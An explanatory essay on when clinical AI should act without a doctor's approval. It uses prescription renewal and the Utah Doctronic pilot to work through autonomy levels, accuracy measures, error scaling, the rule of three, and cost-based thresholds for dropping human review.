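# When AI should move from flagging problems to acting on them, and what a high accuracy rate changes

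## What it means for a system to observe, advise or act

Automated systems take part in many decisions that can hurt people when they go wrong. A system flags when it reports a finding or a recommendation and a person decides what to do. It acts alone when its output takes effect without a person first approving that particular case. For example, suppose a patient who has taken the same blood-pressure tablet for three years asks for a refill. In one clinic, software checks the patient's record and shows the doctor a note that the refill looks safe, and the doctor decides whether to sign the prescription. In another clinic, the software sends the refill to the pharmacy and no doctor sees the request.

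Doctronic is a health-software company whose AI renews prescriptions in a pilot that Utah announced in January 2026. According to its product page, *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program*, the pharmacy receives a standard electronic prescription, the same as one from any licensed provider.

Where should the line between flagging and acting lie when mistakes hurt people, and should a high accuracy figure, such as 99 percent, move it? People already rely on such figures. In a study done before the Utah pilot began, Doctronic's AI chose a treatment plan in line with the clinician's in 99 percent of cases. According to the trade magazine Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), that result convinced the company's founders that their system could renew prescriptions safely, and it impressed the state's Department of Commerce.

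### Four functions that a machine can take over

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) lists four functions that designers can automate: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out.

Renewing a prescription involves all four steps. Software acquires information when it pulls up the medication list, the latest blood tests and the dates when the patient collected earlier supplies. It analyses that information when it checks the list for known drug interactions or estimates the chance that the patient's kidneys have got worse. It selects a decision when it chooses to renew, refuse or pass the request to a doctor. If it chooses to renew, it carries out that decision by sending the prescription.

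Each function can sit anywhere between fully manual and fully automatic, and one system can combine different levels. Automating only the last function, carrying out the decision, does not make a system act alone. In ordinary electronic prescribing, for example, a computer transmits the prescription, but the doctor chooses the drug. Software can also select an action that a person carries out, as when a clerk sends off whatever the screen recommends.

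In their model, Parasuraman and colleagues also say that designers should choose first by the effects on human performance, and second by reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. They reason that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, so a designer who looks only at the machine's error rate overlooks its effect on the person working with it. Experimenters have since found that a faulty system does more harm when it selects the action than when it only analyses information. On this view, a 99 percent accuracy rate is relevant but secondary evidence.

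### Five levels, and one renewal at each of them

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a viewpoint article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, proposes a more specific scale for clinical work, with five levels from A0 to A4. A renewal is a good test of the scale because people disagree about what kind of task it is.

According to Doctronic's proposal to the state, much of prescription renewal is routine, and clinicians often renew without any contact with the patient or after a standard set of questions. But the Utah Medical Board (2026) wrote that each refill requires reassessment and clinical decision-making. In a joint letter on the pilot, the American College of Physicians listed what a renewal may involve, including new symptoms, laboratory monitoring, interactions with other medicines, and whether the patient takes the drug as prescribed.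 Pharmacy Times' *AI Prescription Refills Spark Debate Over Safety* (2026) calls renewal a clinical checkpoint, since a patient's kidney function may have changed or another doctor may have added a drug. These accounts are compatible, because doctors may often renew prescriptions without checking for such problems even though a check may sometimes find one.

Suppose the patient takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug. It can raise potassium and affect the kidneys, so doctors check both with blood tests from time to time. The patient's last test is more than a year old, and the patient has recently started taking ibuprofen every day for a sore knee, which puts further strain on the kidneys. At the five levels, the request might go like this:

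| Level | What the software does | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| A0, informational support | Shows the last prescription, the old blood test and the ibuprofen on one screen | Weighs them, decides, and writes any order |
| A1, advisory decision support | Recommends a blood test before a full renewal | Takes or leaves the advice, and writes any order |
| A2, human-confirmed execution | Fills in two orders, for the test and for a 30-day supply, ready to send | Reads and approves each order before it goes out |
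| A3, bounded delegated action | Sends renewals that meet preset conditions and passes this one to the doctor, because the blood test is too old | Agrees the conditions beforehand and handles the cases that fall outside them |
| A4, adaptive autonomous management | Runs the treatment over months: orders tests, changes the dose as results arrive, times the renewals | Supervises the arrangement and can stop it |

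Two boundaries matter most on this scale. Liu and Liu call one of them, the step from A1 to A2, the action-enablement boundary. Below it, the software produces text for a doctor to consider, while at A2 it produces an order that the pharmacy could fill once the doctor approves it. A doctor decides in both cases, but a doctor who has to write the order must at least think of a drug, a dose and a quantity, while one who is shown a finished order needs only to click. Liu and Liu therefore require authorization at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case.

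The step from A2 to A3 is the delegation boundary. At A3, the software may act without anybody authorizing the individual case at the time. People exercise their judgment in advance, by setting the rules. Somebody decided, for example, that lisinopril belongs on the list and that a blood test counts as recent for twelve months. Those rules can screen only for what the software can find out. If the patient bought the ibuprofen at a supermarket and never mentioned it, and the last blood test was recent, the refill would go through, though a doctor might have asked about painkillers.

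Timing also changes at the delegation boundary. A doctor can still stop a wrong draft at A2, but a wrong order at A3 has reached the pharmacy before anyone looks. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a guide for leaders of academic medical centres, describes such failures as faster, harder to trace and more likely to cascade than a clinician's misreading of a recommendation. Repetition makes them worse. A post on IET EngX, the online community of the Institution of Engineering and Technology, describes one wrong decision as noise, but the same decision applied to 5,000 support tickets as an incident. For such reasons *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, distinguishes drafting an order for approval from placing it autonomously, and recommends human oversight before high-consequence or irreversible actions.

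The levels apply to a task and an action within a particular workflow, not to a whole product. The same software could work at A3 for lisinopril renewals and at A1 for dose changes. Its level can also change over time. Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program* reports that the Utah pilot starts with a clinician overseeing the first 250 refills and then switches to sampling. This is roughly a move from A2 towards A3.

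Other writers also draw the main line between advising and acting. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* places its critical transition at the point where a system moves from giving advice to carrying out delegated tasks. Physicians and nurses interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* separated tools that support decisions from systems that carry out work, although the briefing before the interviews had not introduced that distinction. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), a paper on diagnostic AI in sub-Saharan Africa, counts a system as autonomous if its output can lead to clinical action without mandatory human review. The paper draws the line there because accountability usually rests with whoever makes the decision. A clinician who reviews and endorses the output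 is accountable for it, but without that review it is much less clear who is.

So much agreement suggests that people can recognise the line, but it is weaker evidence that danger begins there. Liu and Liu say that their worked examples illustrate how to classify systems and do not establish that delegated action is safe. They call for independent tests of whether different assessors would give the same system the same level. They also treat greater autonomy as optional, so a system need not aim for A4, and A1 or A2 may remain the right level for a task.

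*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) distinguishes what an AI system can do from what an organization allows it to do, and ties the permitted level to how much accountability the organization is willing to assume. A test score is evidence about capability, but moving a system from A2 to A3 is a decision about permission. An argument for that move based on 99 percent accuracy therefore also has to explain why the accuracy justifies the permission, including what happens in the remaining cases and who answers for them.

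### Where the line blurs

The delegation boundary is sharp on paper, since somebody either approved a case or didn't, but in a working clinic it depends on how closely that person reviewed the case. A flag that people always follow has the same effect as a decision. If a doctor approves 300 drafted renewals at the end of the day after spending four seconds on each, the clinic has an A2 system by its own description but something very close to A3 in effect.

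Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and several writers on levels of autonomy worry about it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks, by the role that remains for the user. At the level where the user is an approver, it lists how to prevent "meaningless approvals" as an open question. The IET EngX post warns that if everything requires approval, approving becomes routine and creates its own risk. The American Medical Informatics Association's *Proposed Policy Positions* calls the phrase "human-in-the-loop" widely endorsed but poorly defined. It adds that having a clinician check the output is not enough, because a clinician has so little information in a single encounter.

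A high approval rate does not by itself show that a doctor has stopped checking the software's drafts, because the drafts may all be right. To find out, somebody has to identify the cases in which the software was wrong and count how many of them the doctor stopped. Until somebody does, the doctor's formal role can mislead, because the doctor remains accountable for a decision that the software in effect made.

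Clearing a case can also count as acting. Suppose a hospital uses software to mark some chest X-rays as normal and takes those images off the radiologist's list. By the definition given at the start, the system acts alone on those patients, even though it orders nothing and treats nobody, because its output takes effect without anyone approving the case. If it misses a tumour, the patient goes home without a person having looked at the image. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) argues for this general kind of division, in which AI acts alone on a subset of patients and supports clinicians with the rest.

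Software that handles renewals can also move from advising to deciding without anyone proposing the change. A clinic might install software that raises an alert on risky requests, which is A1 advice. If staff then renew every request that has no alert, the absence of an alert serves as approval. The software is then deciding those requests and only advising on the ones it flags, so the two outputs need separate ratings on the scale.

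Record-keeping is another example. One participant interviewed for *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) considered an AI that writes up patients' histories and puts them straight into the permanent record with no human oversight. Although this is information work, the mildest of the four functions, the participant expected that with enough patients it would lead to "terrible mistakes" severe enough to affect lives. This is one person's forecast, but it is easy to see how such mistakes could cause harm, since later doctors treat the record as fact.

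### What an accuracy figure counts

Developers usually describe a system's performance with one of a few measures, whether the system flags, clears or prescribes. People often confuse these measures. In the renewal example, the condition is "this refill would be unsafe", and a positive finding is a warning from the software.

- Accuracy is the share of all cases the system gets right, whatever kind of mistake the rest are. Letting an unsafe refill through and holding up a safe one count equally against it.
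- Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the system identifies: of all the unsafe refills, how many drew a warning.
- Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that the system correctly clears: of all the safe refills, how many went through without one.
- Positive predictive value is the share of the system's positive findings that are correct. It tells a doctor who has just seen a warning how likely the refill is to be unsafe.
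- The base rate is how common the condition is among the cases under assessment, here the proportion of all refill requests that would be unsafe.
- Concordance is how often the system and a human reviewer agree. It does not measure how often either of them is right.

Accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value can be calculated only if somebody knows the truth about each case. *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), from the FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, defines a reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether the condition is present. That method can include following patients over time, and where no standard exists, an expert panel may be able to construct one. If researchers compare a new test with something less than a reference standard, the FDA advises them to report agreement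 instead of sensitivity and specificity. It warns that "two tests could agree and both be wrong." If the tests disagree, the new one is not necessarily at fault.

The 99 percent figure that preceded the Utah pilot measures how often the AI agreed with clinicians. Doctronic's proposal, part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), cites a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth encounters. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2 percent of them, and its top diagnosis matched in 81 percent. Where the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers judged the AI's performance superior in 36.1 percent of cases, so a mismatch was not always the AI's error. The study covered urgent care, whereas the pilot covers renewals of drugs that patients already take.

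## What 99 percent accuracy means across thousands of cases

The argument that 99 percent is not good enough for medicine is older than medical AI, and an early version was about doctors and nurses. *Error in Medicine* (Leape, 1994) cited a study of an intensive care unit where staff carried out an average of 178 activities a day for each patient and made 1.7 errors, an error rate a little under 1 percent. Leape described this as a "99% level of proficiency" but added that industry tolerates far fewer failures, particularly in aviation and nuclear power.

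The statistician W. Edwards Deming, whom Leape quotes, thought that even 99.9 percent might not be good enough. At that rate, Deming wrote, O'Hare airport in Chicago would have two unsafe landings a day, the post would lose 16,000 pieces of mail an hour, and banks would deduct 32,000 cheques an hour from the wrong account. Each figure is a thousandth of the total volume, so the mail figure assumes 16 million pieces an hour. These figures don't account for how bad each failure is, and most people would accept 16,000 lost letters sooner than two unsafe landings.

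Berwick and Leape (1999), in *Reducing errors in medicine*, imagined an airline captain telling passengers they had a 97 percent chance of arriving without significant injury, and doubted that anyone would stay aboard. Hospitals had a similar record. Medical care injured 2.9 and 3.7 percent of admitted patients in two large American studies described in the Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000). US airlines in the early 1990s had 0.27 fatalities per million departures.

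Some parts of medicine have come much closer to the airlines' safety record. In the early 1980s, about two patients died per 10,000 anaesthetics, a survival rate of 99.98 percent. By the time of the Institute of Medicine report, the rate was about one death per 200,000 to 300,000. Both survival rates round to 100 percent, but the later death rate was at least 40 times lower.

An accuracy rate also depends on what it counts. The intensive care staff got 99 percent of activities right, but 29 percent of their errors could have caused serious or fatal injury, which works out to one such error per patient every two days. Errors add up in the same way when software takes several steps for each patient. If it gets each of the four steps of a prescription renewal right 99 percent of the time, and errors at different steps are unrelated, it completes only 96 percent of renewals without an error.

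### From errors to people harmed

A simple formula converts an error rate into a number of people:

people harmed = cases × error rate × chance that an error harms × share of errors that nobody catches

Suppose software decides 10,000 patients' cases and gets 1 percent of them wrong, and one in five uncaught errors harms a patient. If nobody catches any of the 100 errors, they harm 20 patients. If somebody catches half of them in time, the rest harm 10. Over a million cases at the same accuracy, with no errors caught, 2,000 patients come to harm. The number of cases is likely to grow once a system acts alone, because it no longer has to wait for a doctor.

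The main difference between flagging a problem and acting on it alone is the share of errors that nobody catches. A doctor who reviews each case may catch some of the software's errors. When the software acts alone, only people further along, such as a pharmacist or the patient, can catch them. These later checks can matter a good deal. In one teaching hospital that the Institute of Medicine describes, pharmacists averted about four prescribing errors per 1,000 medication orders.

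The chance that an error harms someone varies widely, and the 20 percent in the example is only an illustration. The Institute of Medicine report also describes two children's hospitals where 479 of 101,022 medication orders were wrong, an accuracy of 99.5 percent. Of those errors, 27 could have killed a child. *Framing diagnostic error* cites an estimate that 5.7 percent of US emergency department visits involve a diagnostic error and that 0.3 percent of all patients suffer serious, preventable harm from one, or about one patient for every 19 errors. But *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (2026) reports diagnostic errors in 52 of 347 patients. Of those 52, 43 came to some harm and five to major harm. For the 100 errors in the example, these studies would suggest anything from about five people seriously harmed to 83 harmed in some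 way.

Estimates of harm can count the same protection twice. Leape says most errors do no harm because somebody intercepts them or the patient's own defences prevent injury. If researchers measure harm in a hospital where nurses intercept many errors, the harm rate already reflects those interceptions. The same rate would underestimate the harm from software whose errors nobody intercepts.

Policymakers have relied on this kind of multiplication for decades. The Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in American hospitals. The upper figure comes from multiplying 33.6 million admissions by the share that led to an injury from care (3.7 percent), the share of those injuries caused by errors (58 percent), and the share of injuries that ended in death (13.6 percent). The lower figure came from a study in Colorado and Utah, where a smaller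 share of injuries was fatal. Much of the uncertainty therefore lay in how often injuries were fatal, which an accuracy rate does not measure.

### Three systems with the same accuracy

An accuracy rate combines missed cases and false alarms into one number. If 1 percent of 10,000 people are ill, a test with 99 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity finds 99 of the 100 ill people and misses one. It also raises a false alarm for 1 percent of the 9,900 healthy people, or 99 people. Someone who tests positive therefore has a 50 percent chance of being ill.

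A system that labels everyone healthy is also 99 percent accurate, since 9,900 of the 10,000 people are healthy. A system that finds every ill person but wrongly flags 100 healthy people has the same accuracy.

| System | Ill people found | Ill people missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 percent sensitivity and specificity | 99 | 1 | 99 | 99% |
| Calls everyone healthy | 0 | 100 | 0 | 99% |
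| Finds every ill person | 100 | 0 | 100 | 99% |

All three make 100 errors, but which is the most dangerous depends on the illness and on what happens after a positive result. If the test only flags, a doctor checks 198 people and has a chance to tell the 99 who are ill from the 99 who are healthy. If the test starts treatment automatically, 99 healthy people receive treatment they do not need. Whether that is acceptable depends on the action threshold, the probability above which acting should do more good than harm.

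The same test is much more reliable at clearing people. Of the 9,802 it clears, only one is ill. A hospital could reasonably refuse to let it treat anyone and still consider letting it send people home, if one miss in about 10,000 is tolerable for that illness.

These results depend on the base rate. The general formula for positive predictive value is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

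When a system has 99 percent sensitivity and specificity, 92 percent of its alarms are correct in a clinic where one patient in ten is ill, but only 9 percent are correct in a screening programme where one person in a thousand is ill. Its accuracy is 99 percent in both places. A developer who tests the system in a specialist clinic and sells it for screening can therefore truthfully quote the same accuracy, even though about ten in eleven alarms will now be false.

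### Errors that cluster and errors that repeat

The harm formula multiplies averages, which works only if errors are no more common in cases where they do more damage. They may well be more common there. The broadcaster OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) describes a study in which chatbots treated 52 percent of emergency cases as less serious than they were.

Suppose 10,000 people ask a chatbot where to seek care, and 100 of them have an emergency. If the chatbot underestimates the urgency of 52 emergencies and gets everyone else right, it is 99.5 percent accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that an error harms one in two people who have an emergency and one in a hundred who don't. The 52 errors would then harm 26 people, compared with about one if they were spread evenly over all 10,000.

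Doctors' errors are also more common in some conditions than others. *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning* reports missed-diagnosis rates from 2.2 percent for heart attacks to 62.1 percent for spinal abscesses. A fair test of a machine or a person would therefore report results separately for the groups at greatest risk.

Errors that repeat across cases pose a different problem from unrelated ones. Suppose a hundred doctors decide 10,000 cases a year between them, each with a 1 percent error rate, and their errors are unrelated. They will make about 100 errors a year, and nearly always between 70 and 130. Now suppose a single system decides all 10,000 cases. Each year it has a 1 percent chance of a fault that makes every decision wrong, and otherwise it makes no errors. It also averages 100 errors a year over the long run, but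 it makes none in most years and 10,000 in a bad one, far more than a health service could put right quickly.

Real software falls between these extremes. If its rule for dosing one drug in patients with weak kidneys is wrong, every such patient in every clinic that uses the software gets the wrong dose. Doctors in different clinics might forget the rule too, but at different times, and a colleague might notice. Asking the same software for a second opinion is unlikely to catch the error.

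Human errors are not fully independent either. According to *Framing diagnostic error*, agreement among several clinicians can hide a wrong diagnosis. A single correction can fix a shared fault everywhere, but somebody has to find the fault first. Leape thought that hospital injuries attracted so little attention because they happened one at a time in 5,000 different places. A software fault that harms one patient per clinic could escape attention for the same reason, unless somebody pools the clinics' records.

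### What a clean test can show

These calculations assume the error rate is known. In practice, a developer has to estimate it from a test, and a system that makes no errors in the test may still make some in use.

If the true error rate is p, the chance that n unrelated cases all go right is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a run of no errors, statisticians set this chance at 5 percent and solve for p. The answer is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Under this "rule of three," after n cases with no errors, one can be 95 percent confident only that the error rate is below about 3/n.

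Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to early keyhole surgery. They collected published series of operations in which no patient had died or lost a limb from injury to a major blood vessel. The highest risk compatible with the results ranged from 0.4 percent to 12 percent, depending on the series. They concluded that a small series provides hardly any evidence about safety, but warned that a high upper limit from a small series does not mean that the true risk is high.

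By this rule, a developer needs about 300 cases without an error to show an error rate below 1 percent, and about 30,000 to show one below 1 in 10,000. If one error occurs, the second number rises to about 47,000. Even if the first 250 refills in the Utah pilot had no errors, the true error rate could still be 1.2 percent.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, makes a related calculation for tests in which people try to provoke harmful answers from an AI model. A clean result on 520 prompts is good evidence against a harm rate of 1 percent, because a model with that rate would pass only about once in 200 attempts. It is poor evidence about rarer harms. Suppose a tester thinks harm rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 are equally likely. After 520 clean results, the chance the tester assigns to the higher rate should fall only from 50 to 44 percent. Kaur concludes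 that such tests are useful for common harms and far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

The rule also requires that the cases be roughly independent and resemble those the system will handle in use. Thirty thousand renewals of one drug at one clinic would not be enough like the cases a national service handles. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, notes that the rule applies to subgroups as well. If a system makes no errors in 30,000 cases, but those cases include only 300 patients with severe kidney disease, its error rate for those patients could still be as high as 1 percent.

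### The harm that people and delay already do

Expecting software to harm 20 people is no reason to reject it if the present arrangement harms more. The same formula applies to human decisions. According to AHRQ, the US government agency for health care quality research, diagnostic errors affect 1 in 20 outpatients each year. If doctors made errors in 5 percent of the 10,000 cases, each error had the same 20 percent chance of causing harm, and nobody caught the errors, the doctors would harm 100 people, 80 more than the software.

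The count should also include harm from delay. Suppose 3 in 1,000 patients are harmed while waiting for a doctor to approve their case. That is 30 people out of 10,000, more than the software's errors would harm, even if the doctors never make a mistake. The rate is invented, but delays do harm patients. AHRQ says that one in five patients with cancer has a delayed or missed diagnosis, which affects their chance of survival.

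This is a strong reply, and quoting the 20 without a figure for the alternative does not answer it. That figure is hard to find. AHRQ cites estimates that diagnostic errors harm 1 in 14 hospital patients, and that misdiagnosis kills or permanently disables as many as 795,000 Americans a year. The 1-in-14 estimate is based on a review of 675 patients, according to its publisher, BMJ Group. National counts of diagnostic errors vary much more, so much that they cannot be measuring the same thing. *Framing diagnostic error* gives a range of 40,000 to 4 million cases a year, while *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning* applies an error rate of 5 to 20 percent to 1.3 billion visits and arrives at 65 to 260 million.

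Comparing error rates from different tasks can also mislead. The 1-in-20 figure covers diagnosis in general, including hard cases, and counts patients over a year. We can infer little from it about how often doctors make mistakes when renewing a prescription for blood-pressure tablets. If they get those renewals right 99.9 percent of the time, software with 99 percent accuracy would make ten times as many errors.

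Direct comparisons on the same cases are better evidence, and recent ones favour AI. In a study published in *Science* in October 2026, Microsoft's diagnostic system correctly identified 83 percent of complex cases, while generalist physicians who could consult reference materials identified 36 percent, according to WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026). In 100 such cases, the system would make 17 wrong diagnoses and the physicians 64. So a system can be far below 99 percent accuracy and still make many fewer errors than the people it would replace. However, the test was a simulation, and it did not compare the system with specialists working together, as they might on a difficult case.

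Another *Science* study used real patients' records. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model matched and often outperformed doctors, including on cases from a Boston hospital's emergency department. The research company M3 Global Research puts the number of emergency patients at 76. Even if the model had made no errors on those 76 patients, its true error rate could still have been almost 4 percent by the rule of three, so the study could not have ruled out rare but dangerous mistakes.

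Results are weaker when members of the public ask the questions. Penn State researchers found chatbots nearly 76 percent accurate on everyday health questions. We therefore cannot assume, without a new test, that a system that outperforms doctors in one setting will do so in another.

Multiplying the error rate by the number of cases shows that 99 percent accuracy does not by itself make a system safe enough to act alone, because safety also depends on the volume and the stakes. It does not prove that a person should decide instead, since the person may do more harm. Even software that makes fewer errors than doctors should not necessarily act alone, because its errors may be more dangerous, and a doctor who receives its warnings may do better than either would separately.

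A randomised trial in Kenya gives some idea of what such warnings achieve. It enrolled 9,691 patients across 16 clinics run by Penda Health, a primary care network. Penda's tool, AI Consult, reads a clinician's notes during the visit and flags possible mistakes, and the clinician decides what to do about them. Korom and colleagues (2025) had earlier studied the tool across 39,849 patient visits. epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, reports that blinded reviewers in the trial found more appropriate diagnoses and sounder treatment plans in the group with AI. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in that group and 2.0 percent in the other, a difference that was not statistically significant. Perhaps most of the errors the tool prevented would not have harmed patients. The trial could also have missed a modest benefit, because it recorded only about 200 treatment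 failures.

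## How to calculate when a system should act alone

In 1975 Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a method in the *New England Journal of Medicine* for calculating the probability of disease above which a doctor should treat when no further test is available. A similar calculation shows when software should act without a doctor's approval.

### The threshold for treating a patient

Suppose a patient has a disease with probability p, and the only choice is whether to treat. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) defines the benefit of treatment, B, as how much better an ill patient does with treatment than without it, and the harm, H, as how much worse a healthy patient does with treatment than without it. Both have to be in the same unit, such as months of healthy life.

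Treatment gains B with probability p and loses H with probability 1 − p. On average it does more good than harm when

p × B > (1 − p) × H

which rearranges to

p > H ÷ (H + B)

The right-hand side is the action threshold. If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 10, or 10 percent. If the harm is nine times the benefit, it is 90 percent. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* (Jacobs, Keter and colleagues, 2023) gives examples of a low and a high threshold. Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very likely, because it can kill quickly, but they want to be almost certain of cancer before they start chemotherapy.

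The threshold applies to the probability that this patient is ill, not to the accuracy of the test. In the earlier screening example, a positive result from a test with 99 percent sensitivity and specificity meant a 50 percent chance of illness. That result would justify a treatment with a 10 percent threshold but not one with a 90 percent threshold.

The formula rests on some simplifying assumptions. Gouvernet, Fieschi and Giorgi, in *A Convenient Framework for Health and Medical Decision-Making Processes*, list them: the patient has one possible illness, an effective treatment exists, and its benefit and cost are fixed. Djulbegovic and colleagues add that the formula fails when the event that treatment should prevent also defines the disease. A patient who has had a blood clot may take an anticoagulant to prevent another, for example, and doctors diagnose the recurrence by finding the new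 clot. For such cases they treat the diagnosis as certain and ask how high the risk of the event must be:

risk without treatment > harm of treatment ÷ share of events that treatment prevents

If the drug caused serious bleeding in 2 percent of patients and prevented 80 percent of clots, it would be worth taking when the risk of a clot exceeded 2.5 percent. This assumes that a bleed is as bad as a clot. For a patient who thinks a bleed is twice as bad, the threshold doubles to 5 percent. A doctor can ask the patient how the two harms compare, but software that acts alone has to be given a relative weight for them, and a default weight will be wrong for some patients.

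Doctors can often order another test instead of deciding at once. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer therefore derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat above the upper one.

### When to drop human review

The treatment threshold shows what to do for a patient, whoever decides. Whether a person should check the software's decision first is a separate question, and the answer depends on five quantities:

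- e, the software's error rate
- L, the average loss from an error that takes effect
- r, the cost of reviewing one case
- d, the cost of the delay that review causes in one case
- c, the share of the software's errors that review catches

If the software acts alone, the expected loss per case is e × L. This is the earlier harm formula with a price on the harm. If a person reviews every case, the organisation pays r + d each time and still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, so the expected loss is r + d + (1 − c) × e × L. Acting alone is cheaper when

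e × L < r + d + (1 − c) × e × L

which simplifies to

e < (r + d) ÷ (c × L)

Suppose a review costs 20, delay costs nothing, and reviewers catch 60 percent of errors. If an error costs 10,000, review saves an average of 6,000 per error, so the software should act alone only if its error rate is below 20 ÷ 6,000, or 0.33 percent. If an error costs 1,000, the limit is 3.3 percent. Software with 99 percent accuracy should therefore act alone only in the second case. Reviewing its decisions reduces the average cost per case from 100 to 60 when errors cost 10,000, but raises it from 10 to 24 when they cost 1,000.

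In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) proves an equivalent rule for software that reads invoices and bank statements, and concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every field on a document because the consequences of errors, the cost of review and the skill of reviewers vary.

The table shows how the limit moves when these quantities change.

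| Situation | L | c | r + d | Highest error rate for acting alone | Is 99 percent accuracy enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly errors | 10,000 | 60% | 20 | 0.33% | No |
| Cheaper errors | 1,000 | 60% | 20 | 3.3% | Yes |
| Costly errors that staff can usually reverse | 1,090 | 60% | 20 | 3.1% | Yes |
| Costly errors, and waiting is dangerous | 10,000 | 60% | 70 | 1.2% | Yes |
| Costly errors and weak reviewers | 10,000 | 10% | 20 | 2.0% | Yes |

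In the reversible case, staff notice nine in ten wrong decisions in time and undo each one for 100, so the average loss per wrong decision falls from 10,000 to 1,090. The figure for dangerous waiting is based on the assumption that one patient in 200 suffers a loss of 10,000 before the reviewer gets to the case, which adds an average of 50 to the cost of each review.

With the weak reviewers, acting alone comes out ahead only because the organisation is paying for a check that hardly works. The software is no more accurate, and its errors cost as much as before. The organisation could drop the check, but it could also improve it. At an error rate of 1 percent and a loss of 10,000 per error, a review that costs 20 per case pays for itself once reviewers catch more than a fifth of the errors. The 60 percent used here is only an illustration, and experiments would have to measure how many errors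 reviewers catch in practice.

Reviewers can also introduce errors by changing correct decisions. Lonkar recommends counting these changes separately from the errors reviewers correct and the errors they accept. The effect can be large because correct decisions are much more common than wrong ones. Suppose reviewers catch 60 percent of the errors but wrongly change one correct decision in 200. In 10,000 reviewed cases with 100 errors, they remove 60 errors and add about 50. If each error costs 10,000 and each review costs 20, a review prevents only about 10 in losses on average, so the software should act alone.

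The rule compares acting alone with acting after review. Showing that the software is worth using at all also requires a comparison with people who decide without it.

### Deciding case by case

It is often better to let the software decide the cases it is likely to get right and send the rest to a person than to have a person review every case or none.

Suppose software decides 10,000 cases with 99 percent accuracy, making 9 errors in 9,000 easy cases and 91 in 1,000 hard ones. Each error costs 10,000, each review costs 20, and reviewers catch 60 percent of errors. The total cost is 1,000,000 if the software acts alone on every case, 600,000 if people review every case, and 474,000 if they review only the hard ones. Reviewing only the hard cases leaves about five more errors than reviewing everything, but it saves 9,000 reviews.

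The mathematics goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which described the best rule for machines that can either classify a pattern or reject it. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and k for a rejection, the machine should answer only when the probability of its best answer exceeds 1 − k. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two possible answers and a rejection penalty of 0.2. The machine answers yes when the probability of yes is above 80 percent, answers no when it is below 20 percent, and rejects everything in between. Pauker and Kassirer's two thresholds also create three ranges, with a further test in the middle range instead of a rejection.

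Chow's rule is the review rule applied to one case at a time. If an error costs 10,000 and reviewers catch 60 percent of errors for 20 a case, the software should act alone only on cases where its chance of being right exceeds 99.67 percent. The cost of rejection, which here means sending a case to a reviewer, can also differ between cases, as in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). A clinic could therefore set a lower threshold for a patient who is about to run out of tablets than for one with a month's supply.

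Later work on "selective prediction" evaluates such systems by their coverage and selective risk. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines coverage as the probability that the system answers, and selective risk as its average loss on the cases it answers. In the example above, coverage is 90 percent and the error rate on those cases is 0.1 percent. Neither number means much without the other, because a system can usually lower its error rate by answering fewer cases.

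The share of cases a system can handle alone depends heavily on how well it can tell its good answers from its bad ones. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared ways of measuring confidence in small language models. On one set of science questions, with errors limited to 10 percent, Qwen-7B could answer 0.9 percent of the questions when the confidence score came from the average probability of the words in its answers, and 46.3 percent when it checked its own answers instead. The gain was much smaller on a test of common misconceptions, where a simpler score did better.

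Deferral has to handle two kinds of difficulty, which *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) calls ambiguity and novelty. A case is ambiguous when patients with the same recorded details have different outcomes, perhaps because the record leaves out something important, and more training data will not help. A case is novel when it is unlike anything in the training data, and a system can be confident and wrong about it. A preset condition, such as a recent blood test, filters cases before the software makes any prediction. Hendrickx and colleagues note that a separate filter makes it clear why a case went to a person, but cannot learn from the predictor's mistakes.

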